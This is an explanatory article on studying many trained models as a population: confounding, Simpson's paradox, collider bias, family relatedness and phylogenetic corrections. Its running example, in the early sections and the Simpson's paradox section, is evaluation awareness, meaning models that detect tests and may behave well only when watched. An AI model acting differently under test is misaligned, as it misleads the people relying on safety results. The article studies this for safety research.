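# Studying Many Trained Models at Once: Population Studies as a Research Method in Machine Learning

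## What a study of many trained models is

A population study in machine learning treats each trained model as one observation. Researchers gather many models, from a few dozen to thousands, measure the same things on each, and look for patterns that hold across the collection. Some download other people's published models, while others train the whole population themselves, varying chosen settings according to a plan. Much of the statistical vocabulary comes from the social sciences, where researchers often cannot run the experiments they want.

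For example, a researcher might ask whether larger language models are better at detecting when they are being tested. Size here means the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness, and they care about it because a model that behaves well only during tests makes safety results look better than they should.

The easiest way to start is to study one model closely. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) on contrasting pairs of prompts, and took the average difference as a direction that separates testing from ordinary use. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations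 pointed along that direction. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their preferred probe reached 0.816, against 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a rule that looked only at prompt length. This model's activations therefore do distinguish testing from ordinary use, but a study of one model can't show how that depends on model size.

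A controlled experiment would train the same model at several sizes and keep everything else the same. The standard example is the set of models described in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It has eight sizes, up to 12 billion parameters, and two versions of the training text, one with duplicates removed. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) reports that all sizes trained for 143,000 steps with the same data order. In a preliminary release, three of the sizes had used batches of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) while the others used 2 million, so the team reran the training to remove the difference. If scores rise with size in this set, little besides size can explain the rise. But the set covers a limited range of sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found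 that models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were barely better than chance at spotting tests, and more than half of Pythia's sizes are that small.

The last kind of study is the survey, which uses existing models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of probe to 15 models from four families, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that evaluation awareness rises with size along a power law. The survey required no training and covered a far wider range of sizes than an academic group could afford to produce. But it can't isolate the effect of size, because the large models differ from the small ones in many other ways.

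### Checkpoints, families and recipes

The number of models in a study depends on what counts as a model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the values of its parameters) from one moment during or after training, and a single training run can produce hundreds. A base model is the result of training from scratch on a large body of text. Developers usually train it further, and each resulting model is called a derivative model. People also make derivative models by merging two models, storing the weights at lower precision (quantizing), or attaching a small trained add-on called an adapter.

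Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows most of these at once. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared it at two sizes and four stages: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, the model after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final "Think" version. These eight checkpoints come from only two base models. Related models may provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, which is a problem for any survey.

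A training recipe is everything the makers control, including the architecture, data, optimizer settings and random seed. In rare cases, two public models differ in only one part of the recipe. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares such a pair, the 32-billion-parameter Think versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. The two share a base model and all later training data, but Olmo 3.1 had roughly three more weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards correct answers. About twice as large a share of Olmo 3.1's responses mention a possible test in their written reasoning, and the longer training is the obvious explanation.

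"Family" has two meanings. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), a family is a set of models at different scales that share the central parts of a recipe, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In studies of descent, a family is all the models derived from one base model, whoever made them. A comparison across sizes can be misleading if the models' recipes also differ. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks how models' output layers develop during training, uses Pythia as its controlled family because every size has 154 public checkpoints and uses the same tokenizer and data order. It also examines OLMo-2, but doesn't place it on the same size axis as Pythia because the two differ in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and schedule.

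Researchers most often compare the models' benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that two laboratories can, in principle, get comparable numbers.

"Larger" needs some care too, because a model can be large in parameters and yet have had little training. Many studies therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, and estimate it as

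C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a sum, as *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) sets out: about 2 operations per parameter per token to run the model forward, and about 4 to run the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. A 70-billion-parameter model with 200 billion tokens comes to exactly the same figure. Rank the two by parameters and they are a factor of ten apart; rank them by compute and they are level.

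The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines N as the number of active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so their total parameter count would overstate the compute. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model also generates the answers it trains on.

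### Three kinds of claim

Measurements of many models can support different kinds of claims. A descriptive claim is about how common a trait is. For example, Nayan and colleagues found that 24 of their 37 open models did better than chance at distinguishing tests from real use. Generalizing that figure to all open models requires a representative sample.

A predictive claim is about what the next model will score. The basic tools are correlation and regression. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Regression fits a formula to the data, most simply a line, whose slope is the average change in score for a given change in model size. Prediction requires that the next model come from much the same process as the earlier ones, but not that anyone know why the line slopes upward.

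A causal claim is about what would happen if the makers changed the recipe, and it asks for much more. The fullest account of what it asks for is by König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They start from a fixed recipe ψ, a change to it a (the "treatment") and an outcome y, and define the recipe-specific treatment effect as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

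The effect for a given recipe is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The symbol ∅ stands for leaving the recipe alone, and E for averaging over uncontrolled random variation. For the question about tests, ψ might be the recipe of a 2-billion-parameter model, a the decision to give it 27 billion parameters and leave the rest as it was, and y its AUROC. Each recipe has its own effect, so the question has no single answer, and "larger models know better" is true in general only if those effects all have the same sign.

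König and colleagues then take four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether a finite, noisy sample gives a precise enough estimate, which is a worry with 15 models. Internal validity concerns whether a reliable association is causal. External validity concerns whether an effect that is real for one training recipe also holds for the recipe one cares about, such as a frontier model's rather than Pythia's. Construct validity concerns whether the measurements capture what they are meant to capture. An AUROC for spotting tests lacks construct validity if the model is only recognising the layout of benchmark questions, and Nayan and colleagues found that several of their better detectors dropped to about chance once they separated layout from purpose.

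No design is strong on all four. A controlled experiment on small models has strong internal validity, but its value depends on the result carrying over to large ones. A survey provides evidence at the scale of interest, but König and colleagues consider internal validity its main weakness, because of confounding and selection bias (distortion from the way models enter the sample).

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes the two move together even where neither affects the other. Calendar time is one example. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less training compute, but their architectures are not the only thing that changed. Over the same years, developers also tuned their training data towards the tasks in the benchmarks, so a plot of architecture against score cannot separate the two effects. Test detection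 raises a similar problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest model in each closed developer's line was the best at detecting when it was being tested. That model may be larger, trained differently, or trained on more writing about AI tests, and these explanations are hard to separate because closed developers routinely keep even parameter counts secret.

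Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. To interpret an association as an effect, researchers have to assume exchangeability, meaning that the models with the treatment do not differ systematically from those without it in other ways that matter. They cannot test that assumption with observational data alone. They can adjust only for confounders they have observed, and many developers who publish weights do not publish the training data mix.

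### When the pooled trend points the wrong way

Confounding can exaggerate a trend or, worse, reverse it. Here are six models from two families, all invented, each with a score for how well it tells tests from real use.

| Family | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 0.60 |
| A | 2 billion | 0.58 |
| A | 4 billion | 0.56 |
| B | 16 billion | 0.80 |
| B | 32 billion | 0.78 |
| B | 64 billion | 0.76 |

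Across all six models, the correlation between score and size (on a scale where each step is a doubling) is about 0.85, and the regression line rises by 0.04 per doubling. But within both family A and family B, each doubling lowers the score by 0.02. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across pooled groups vanishes or reverses within each group. The pooled line rises only because family B has both the bigger models and the higher scores, perhaps because its makers chose different data. When family is added to the regression as a second variable, the slope for size becomes −0.02.

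The pooled line is still a fair description of these six models, and it could predict well if future large models come from makers like B's. But it would mislead the makers of A, whose score would fall if they trained a bigger model the way they trained the others. The within-family slope is a better estimate of how size affects the score, but it is imperfect because a developer may train its small models on fewer tokens than its large ones, or on a large model's outputs.

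Something close to this has happened with real models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) retested the power law of Chaudhary and colleagues with more sizes per family. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe's AUROC fell as the models grew, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it went up and down. This is not strictly Simpson's paradox, because the rising trend came from a different set of models. The earlier survey used Gemma 3 and left Qwen out of its main analysis. The result is still a good reason to distrust a pooled size trend until someone has plotted it separately for each family.

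### Why the method spread

Surveys of existing models are common despite these weaknesses, mainly because training new models is expensive. A frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of specialised processors to train, as König and colleagues note, and at that scale even the developers can afford to train only once. Nobody is going to pay for the ideal experiment, which would train many such models with the change and many without it.

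Ruan and colleagues point out that most researchers lack the compute to train models of many sizes themselves, and that a typical open family has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. But hundreds of open models existed by 2024, so the team collected 77 base models from 21 families instead of training any.

Downloadable weights also don't change, whereas a closed model can change while keeping the same name, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available for anyone to check. A closed service may also add hidden instructions and filters, so a score measures the whole product rather than the model alone.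 It also gives no access to activations, so researchers can't use the probes that several of these studies depend on. Surveys therefore rely heavily on models that anyone can download, so it matters how those models became public.

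## Which models reach public collections, and how they are related

Researchers who want existing models usually get them from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model for others to download. In February 2026 it hosted 2.67 million public repositories, each holding one model's files and documentation (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). Sampling is still a problem even with this many models, because people choose what to upload and many uploads are modified copies of the same few base models.

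### What the censuses found

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site. They reconstructed family trees from tags in which uploaders state which model they started from and how they changed it. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models in five generations. The base model has 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned models as children. Only two of these 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants.

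Family sizes are very uneven. The team counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, which give almost 120 million pairs of siblings. The average fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 siblings, which is only possible if some parents have very many children.

To measure resemblance, the team compared the models' metadata, the short text labels that give a model's licence, task, languages and software. Models from the same tree were much more alike than random pairs. More surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child were a copy of its parent with a few random changes, siblings would resemble each other less, because they would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. The children must therefore tend to change in the same direction. However, this result is about labels and may be weak evidence about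 weights or behaviour, because siblings are often made with the same fine-tuning software, which can fill in the same labels for all of them.

In 15% of the links, the child model carries a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of these changes run in one direction, from company licences that restrict use, such as Google's Gemma licence, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. The Gemma terms require anyone who passes on a derivative model to pass on the terms too, so some of these changes probably break the licence. The team concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement, though careless labelling could produce much the same pattern.

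Language labels tend to shift from many languages in a parent model to English alone in its child. Uploaders choose which languages to list, and a model fine-tuned on English text may still be able to write French. Derivative models are also the most poorly documented, though theirs is the history a researcher most needs to know. A parent's model card (the page that describes a model) is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

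A count of uploads gives an unused model the same weight as a widely used one. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads instead. The team, which includes Hugging Face staff, used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, fewer than half, which made up 97.6% of all downloads.

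Even downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because some software fetches old models automatically. For example, the programming library vLLM downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model, whenever its automatic tests run. Longpre and colleagues therefore based many of their results only on downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. The account with the largest share, 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. It and two similar groups together received over 22%.

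It is harder to say how much of the total is derivative. Paid annotators recorded how each model was made for the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of values (an adapter is the usual example), accounted for 8.8% in 2025, and merged models for 1.3%. The categories can overlap, so these percentages can't be added to get the derivative share. The ranking of developers also depends on whether a download of a quantized Qwen model is credited to the group that quantized it or to Alibaba, which trained it.

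In these data, the size of a typical downloaded model also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The mean rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

A third study, *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), used the data of Laufer and colleagues to trace vision-language models, which take both images and text, through the family trees. This ability arrived with a small number of new models and then spread as people fine-tuned them. The pattern resembles what biologists call a founder effect, in which a few individuals start a population and their traits dominate it afterwards. Of 1,063 fine-tuning links that led to a vision-language model, 94.5% started from another vision-language model and 4.7% from a text model. Text models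 had 22,928 fine-tuned children in the data, of which 50 were vision-language models.

Cebrian reports that three founders account for 48.9% of the links between vision-language models. However, the shares of the 15 founders in the published table already add up to 100%, so the figure is probably a share of the links attributed to those 15, and the three founders' share of all links would be lower.

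However, the records understate how closely the models are related. Uploaders report parents themselves, and about 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent. The second most used founder, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, is built around a language model from Mistral, and four of the top seven founders are Qwen models from Alibaba. A study that treated each founder as independent would miss LLaVA's connection to Mistral and the Qwen models' connection to each other.

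### From a training run to a row in a data set

A model can appear in a survey only if it has been trained, released, documented and evaluated, runs with standard software, and meets the survey's own rules.

Public collections leave out most failed training runs, because developers try many settings before choosing one and have little reason to upload a run that went wrong. If a high learning rate ruins nine runs out of ten and developers upload only the tenth, anyone surveying public models will find that models trained this way do fine. The same bias can affect claims about which architecture works best.

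Public collections also lack many of the most capable models, because their developers don't make them available to download. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected 139 model releases from 11 leading developers in 2025. Of these, 35 were closed and only 10 were fully open-source. Models that a company keeps for internal use don't appear in such a list. Applying a trend fitted to downloadable models to the most capable systems therefore requires extrapolating beyond the data.

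In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues studied whether developers who evaluate their models also document the risks. They started with every repository on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024 and kept only those with the information they needed.

| Requirement, each added to the ones above | Models left |
|---|---|
| On Hugging Face | 700,072 |
| Accessible and ready to use | 456,545 |
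| Known number of parameters | 140,783 |
| Known amount of training data | 7,092 |
| On the site's main language-model leaderboard | 789 |

The final sample includes about one model in 900. Each of these requirements is reasonable, but each changes the population. The team excluded gated repositories, which require permission to open, if their contents were private. Longpre and colleagues point out that many major models, including Meta's Llama series, are now gated, so a rule against gated models can remove the original model in a large family and keep its descendants. Parameter counts are available automatically only for models in certain file formats. For a fine-tuned model, the linked training data is usually the fine-tuning set, not the far larger body of text used to train the base model.

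Requiring known training data also excludes a larger share of model downloads than it used to. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose makers disclosed and shared their training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% by 2025. A survey that requires disclosed data will therefore lean towards older models, and its comparisons between old and recent models will depend on the minority of recent developers who still publish their data.

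Requiring a documented evaluation would narrow the set further, since only 15.9% of the 456,545 usable models had any evaluation in their documentation. Only 2.2% had anything on risks or limitations. Chakraborti and colleagues got the 2.2% figure after removing placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts and earlier counts had included.

Developers choose which benchmark scores to report. In the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues examined, the announcements highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. A table compiled from announcements would therefore be mostly blank. The blanks are probably not random, since developers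 have a reason to leave out poor results, although the study can't show what the missing scores were. Researchers can avoid this problem by running every model through the same tests themselves, but they have to pay for access to closed models and can't test unreleased ones.

Leaderboards apply the same tests to everyone, but their scores are also subject to selection because developers can submit several versions of a model and keep the best result. The highest of ten noisy scores is on average higher than a single score, even if all ten versions are equally good. Chakraborti and colleagues used each model's best score and included the number of attempts in their regression to allow for this.

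Finally, a study's own rules limit which models it includes. Wu and colleagues, who wanted to know what makes a model popular, began with 2,669,500 distinct repositories. They removed those less than 180 days old, which left 1,935,844, and then those smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 million bytes), which left 967,002. They then required at least two "likes" from users, which removed 93% of the remaining repositories and left 66,909. The size rule was meant to remove repositories with no model in them, but it also excludes many adapters and, at two bytes per parameter, any model with fewer than about 157 million parameters.

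Many surveys choose models by popularity, which is commonly measured by downloads or likes. In the data of Wu and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.36. By either measure, popular models had longer documentation with more code examples, so a survey of the most popular models over-represents well-documented ones.

### How selection creates a trend

Filters do more than shrink a sample. They can create an association between two traits that have nothing to do with each other.

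Suppose that out of 100 models, half are good at mathematics and half reliably refuse dangerous requests. The two traits are independent, so 25 models have both, 25 have neither, and 25 have each one alone. Now suppose developers release only models with at least one of the traits.

| | Refuses reliably | Doesn't refuse reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Good at mathematics | 25 released | 25 released |
| Not good at mathematics | 25 released | 25 never released |

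Half of the 50 released models that are good at mathematics refuse reliably. All 25 released models that aren't good at mathematics refuse reliably, because developers didn't release the ones that lacked both traits. The two traits were uncorrelated among all the models that developers trained, but their correlation is −0.5 among the released ones. Someone who studied only the released models might conclude that mathematical ability makes models less safe.

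Statisticians call this collider bias. As with confounding, collecting more released models doesn't remove the bias. A researcher would need either some of the unreleased models or a good idea of how developers decide what to release.

It can be hard to tell whether this has happened in a real study. Among their 789 leaderboard models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy went with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. They think competition for rank draws attention away from safety, which is plausible. But the sample includes only models whose makers shared the training data and submitted the model to the leaderboard. If some makers did so because their model scored well and others because they care about openness, a negative association would appear even if competition had no effect. The result also rests on few cases, since only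 about 69 models (8.7%) documented risks and the regression has two dozen predictors.

### Counting independent models

Two models fine-tuned from the same base often get similar scores, so testing both gives less information than testing two unrelated models. This loss is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose there are k families with m models each, so n = k × m models in total. Each model's score has variance σ². Scores of two models from the same family have correlation ρ, and scores from different families are uncorrelated. The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² each. Every model also has m − 1 relatives, which gives n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. So

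Var(average) = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the models were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average.

With 400 models in 20 families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 400 models carry as much information as 400 / 10.5, or about 38, independent ones. The answer depends heavily on the correlation:

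| Correlation within families | Effective sample size of the 400 models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 |

As the families grow, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, which is 40 in this example, so even a million more fine-tuned models from the same 20 families would add less information than two independent models. Models from new families add much more. At the same correlation, and with equal family sizes, Ruan and colleagues' 77 base models from 21 families would count as about 33 independent models, nearly as many as the 400 models do.

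Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose one of the 20 families has 210 models and the other 19 have 10 each. There are still 400 models, but a simple average over them now has an effective sample size of about 7, because a single family dominates it. Weighting each family's average by its precision, which here means nearly equal weights, raises the figure back to about 37. Because family sizes on Hugging Face are so uneven, an unweighted average over downloaded models is a poor choice.

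These figures apply to averages. For a regression slope, the penalty also depends on how the predictor varies. In roughly the simplest case, the factor becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρ, where ρₓ is the correlation of the predictor within families. If all models in a family share the same architecture, ρₓ is 1 and the full penalty applies to a comparison of architectures. If every family contains the same mix of small and large models, the estimated effect of size loses little or no precision.

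### How much do scores run in families?

The best evidence that ancestry matters for scores comes from *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, in which Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's performance from its relatives' results. They used 2,934 models from a later edition of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with answers to about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks.

Their simplest method predicts a model's result on a question by averaging the results of its close relatives on the same question. A more elaborate one gives every model u a list of numbers mᵤ and every question i a list xᵢ, and estimates the chance of a correct answer from how well the two match. It learns the numbers from known results, with an added penalty

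½ Σ Aᵤᵥ ‖mᵤ − mᵥ‖²

where Aᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the models u and v derives directly from the other and 0 if not. The penalty pulls the numbers for a parent and child together, so the method can say something about a new model before anyone has tested it much. For comparison, the team trained a neural network that knew each model's size, architecture and type (fine-tuned, merged or other) but not its ancestry.

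On 200 held-out models, the elaborate method's predictions had a correlation of 0.579 with the true scores. Simply averaging the results of a few relatives, with no other information about the model, reached 0.523, about twice the 0.256 of the network that used size, architecture and type but not ancestry. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of ancestry, because the network did not use the amount of training data, which earlier work had found to be one of the most useful predictors.

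Results were more mixed within a single family. For descendants of Qwen 2.5 7B, the elaborate method reached 0.719, but simple averaging fell to 0.367, below the network's 0.460. This test had only 18 held-out models, so the exact figures are uncertain. Averaging relatives worked fairly well (0.433) on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but badly (0.175) on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes instruction-following a lot but leaves specialised knowledge mostly unchanged.

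If that is right, no single correlation can be used in the design effect for every study. The same 400 models might count as 30 independent models in a study of scientific knowledge and as 100 in a study of instruction-following. Safety traits could be strongly or weakly correlated within families, especially since some people fine-tune models to remove their safety training. Researchers who know which models belong to the same family can estimate the correlation for their own measurements as the share of total variance that lies between families.

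### What to do about it

Linguists have faced this problem for much longer, and they call it Galton's problem. Languages inherit features from common ancestors, so a pattern found in 50 related languages may come from a single historical accident. Linguists' remedies apply fairly directly to models.

The oldest remedy is to keep one language, or one model, per family. This is simple, and the remaining models are roughly independent. But in the example above it leaves only 20 models, while the full sample carried as much information as 38 independent ones. Researchers also have to choose which model represents each family, and they can no longer check whether a trend holds within families.

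Weighting keeps all the data and gives each family the same total weight. In the sample of languages used in *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021), 54% put the verb before the object and use prepositions, as English does. The share drops to 28% when every family counts equally, because this word order is common in several very large families. The drawback is that a language with no known relatives counts as much as a family of hundreds, so an error in measuring that language affects the result as much as the same error in every member of a large family.

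A researcher can also keep the estimate and correct only its uncertainty. Standard errors clustered by family add up the regression's errors within each family before measuring how much they vary, so 20 related models with errors in the same direction count as one large error. Most statistics software can do this in one line of code. But the method needs a fair number of families, and with only a handful the standard errors tend to be too small. It also doesn't correct for confounding, so the slope can still be misleading even if its margin of error is more accurate.

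Hierarchical models go further and estimate correlations between and within families separately. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) examines 1,182 languages and finds that those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Treating each language as independent gives a correlation of 0.39, with little uncertainty. A hierarchical model gives a correlation of 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them, so there is no sign that languages gain sounds as their populations grow. Some families have both large populations and many sounds, which Jäger attributes to geography and history.

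The pattern resembles the earlier example of Simpson's paradox with model size and test scores. However, a simple hierarchical model assumes that all members of a family are equally related, so Spanish would be as close to Greek as to Portuguese. With AI models, it would treat two fine-tuned copies of the same chat model as no more closely related than two models that share only a distant base. It also requires several families with several members each, which small surveys often lack.

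Holding out whole families tests whether a formula works for models from a source it wasn't fitted to. Jäger and Wahle tested their models by holding out whole language families, because leaving out one language at a time would keep its closest relatives in the data and make prediction look too easy. The equivalent for AI models is to leave out everything from one developer, fit the formula to the rest and predict the missing scores. In Wu and colleagues' study of popularity, classifiers did well on models from the group they were trained on, but their AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.17 on average when applied to other types of model or contributor. Tamura and colleagues' method can't pass a test that holds out whole families, because it depends on having relatives in the data, and they acknowledge that it works less well for new architectures without a clear lineage. Holding out developers doesn't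 correct the slope, though, and with only five or six developers, the result can depend a great deal on which one is left out.

The remaining approach uses the whole family tree. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing pairs of sister species instead of individual ones. Subtracting one sister's traits from the other's cancels out whatever both inherited from their common ancestor, so the difference reflects only what has changed since they separated. The method divides each difference by the square root of the total time along both branches, because species that separated long ago have had more time to diverge. It then estimates the ancestor's traits, treats the ancestor as a species and repeats the comparison one step closer to the root. A tree with n species yields n − 1 independent differences, which can be used in an ordinary regression. For two models fine-tuned from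 the same base, the question would be whether the one with more extra training also gained more on the benchmark.

Later versions allow for traits that keep returning towards a typical value. Jäger uses one in which the covariance between two languages is

Cov = (σ² / 2λ) × e^(−λt)

where t is the length of the path between them in the tree, σ controls the size of the random changes and λ is the strength of the pull back. Close relatives are very similar and the similarity fades with distance. With this method the correlation between population and sounds within families was −0.04, and indistinguishable from zero. But the method doesn't erase every correlation. Jäger also tested whether languages that use more prefixes tend to have prepositions. The hierarchical model couldn't settle whether this holds within families, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to 0.98. The tree-based model put the correlation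 at 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62.

For AI models, the main difficulty is estimating the lengths of the tree's branches. Jäger estimated them from how much basic vocabulary had changed. With models, one could use the number of training tokens since the split or the distance between the weights, but these could give quite different answers. Felsenstein's original method also assumes that changes are random, with no preferred direction, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that siblings tend to change in the same way. A statistical model in which traits are pulled towards a common value fits that finding better.

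Model researchers have one advantage over biologists, which is that the ancestors of the models they study usually still exist. They can test the base model directly, instead of estimating what it was like, and subtract its score from the scores of the models derived from it. This removes the most uncertain step of the calculation, although any error in the base model's score still affects all the resulting differences.

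### Models with several parents

All tree-based methods assume that each model has one parent. A merged model has two or more, usually because someone has averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models. Its ancestry is a network, with several paths back to the same base or to different ones. The formula needs a single distance t between two cousins, which a merged model doesn't have. A merged model also can't be paired with a sister for subtraction, because it belongs on two branches at once. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of resemblance for this reason.

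Whether that matters depends on the sample. On Hugging Face as a whole, merged models are much rarer than other derivative models. But they are common on the leaderboard, perhaps because merging takes little compute and can gain a few points. Tamura and colleagues trained on a set of 105 Qwen 2.5 7B descendants, 60 of which were merged, so dropping merges from such a sample would remove more than half of it.

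Their penalty avoids the problem because it only needs a list of which models are directly linked, and a merged model can be linked to each parent. However, it treats all links alike, so a merge that takes 90% of its weights from one parent is tied equally closely to both, and a light fine-tune counts the same as a heavy one.

No method can correct for relationships that nobody recorded. Linguists face a similar problem because languages borrow from unrelated neighbours, and Jäger notes that a family tree doesn't account for such contact. In the same way, training on another developer's outputs can make two models alike even though neither descends from the other, and their makers may never mention it.

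## Populations trained on purpose

Researchers who train a population themselves know how all the models are related and choose each model's settings. Some build such collections, often called model zoos, to learn how to judge a model from its weights alone. This section covers what planned populations show about training.

In a public collection, the deeper networks may also be newer and have been trained on better data. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to train a full grid, with one model for every combination of the chosen settings. Each depth then occurs equally often with each learning rate, optimizer and other setting, so none of those settings can explain why deep networks score differently from shallow ones on average. The difference is a causal effect of depth, averaged over the grid, and may not hold for depths or learning rates outside it.

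The researchers also see the runs that fail. They may discard these runs, but they can report how many and why, which they can't do for the failed runs behind public models.

The main drawback is cost, which keeps the models small. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviewed 51 papers on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's size and amount of training data to its loss, the prediction error that training reduces. It is usually fitted to models trained for the purpose. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion.

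Grids also grow quickly. Seven settings with three values each require 3⁷ = 2,187 models. An eighth setting would raise that to 6,561, and a fourth value for each of the original seven would raise it to 16,384.

### The search for measures that predict generalization

A network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still make mistakes on new ones. The generalization gap is its error on new data minus its error on the training data. Theorists have proposed dozens of measures, computed from a trained network and its training data, that should be larger when the gap is larger. Most had been tested on only a few models before Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 of these measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

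The team trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The seven settings were depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimizer, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (steadily pulling the weights towards zero). Repeat runs and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. The team stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in the remaining training loss could predict the gap. It says it discarded fewer than 5% of the networks for not reaching that loss.

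To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of networks and asks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.4 means that the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly. But in this population, a measure that captured only a network's depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would still reach 0.362. The team therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in a single setting. It averaged the results for each setting, then across the seven settings, and called the result Ψ. The depth-only measure gets a Ψ of 0.11.

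| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (based on how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness (how easily changes to the weights raise the error) | 0.400 | 0.398 |
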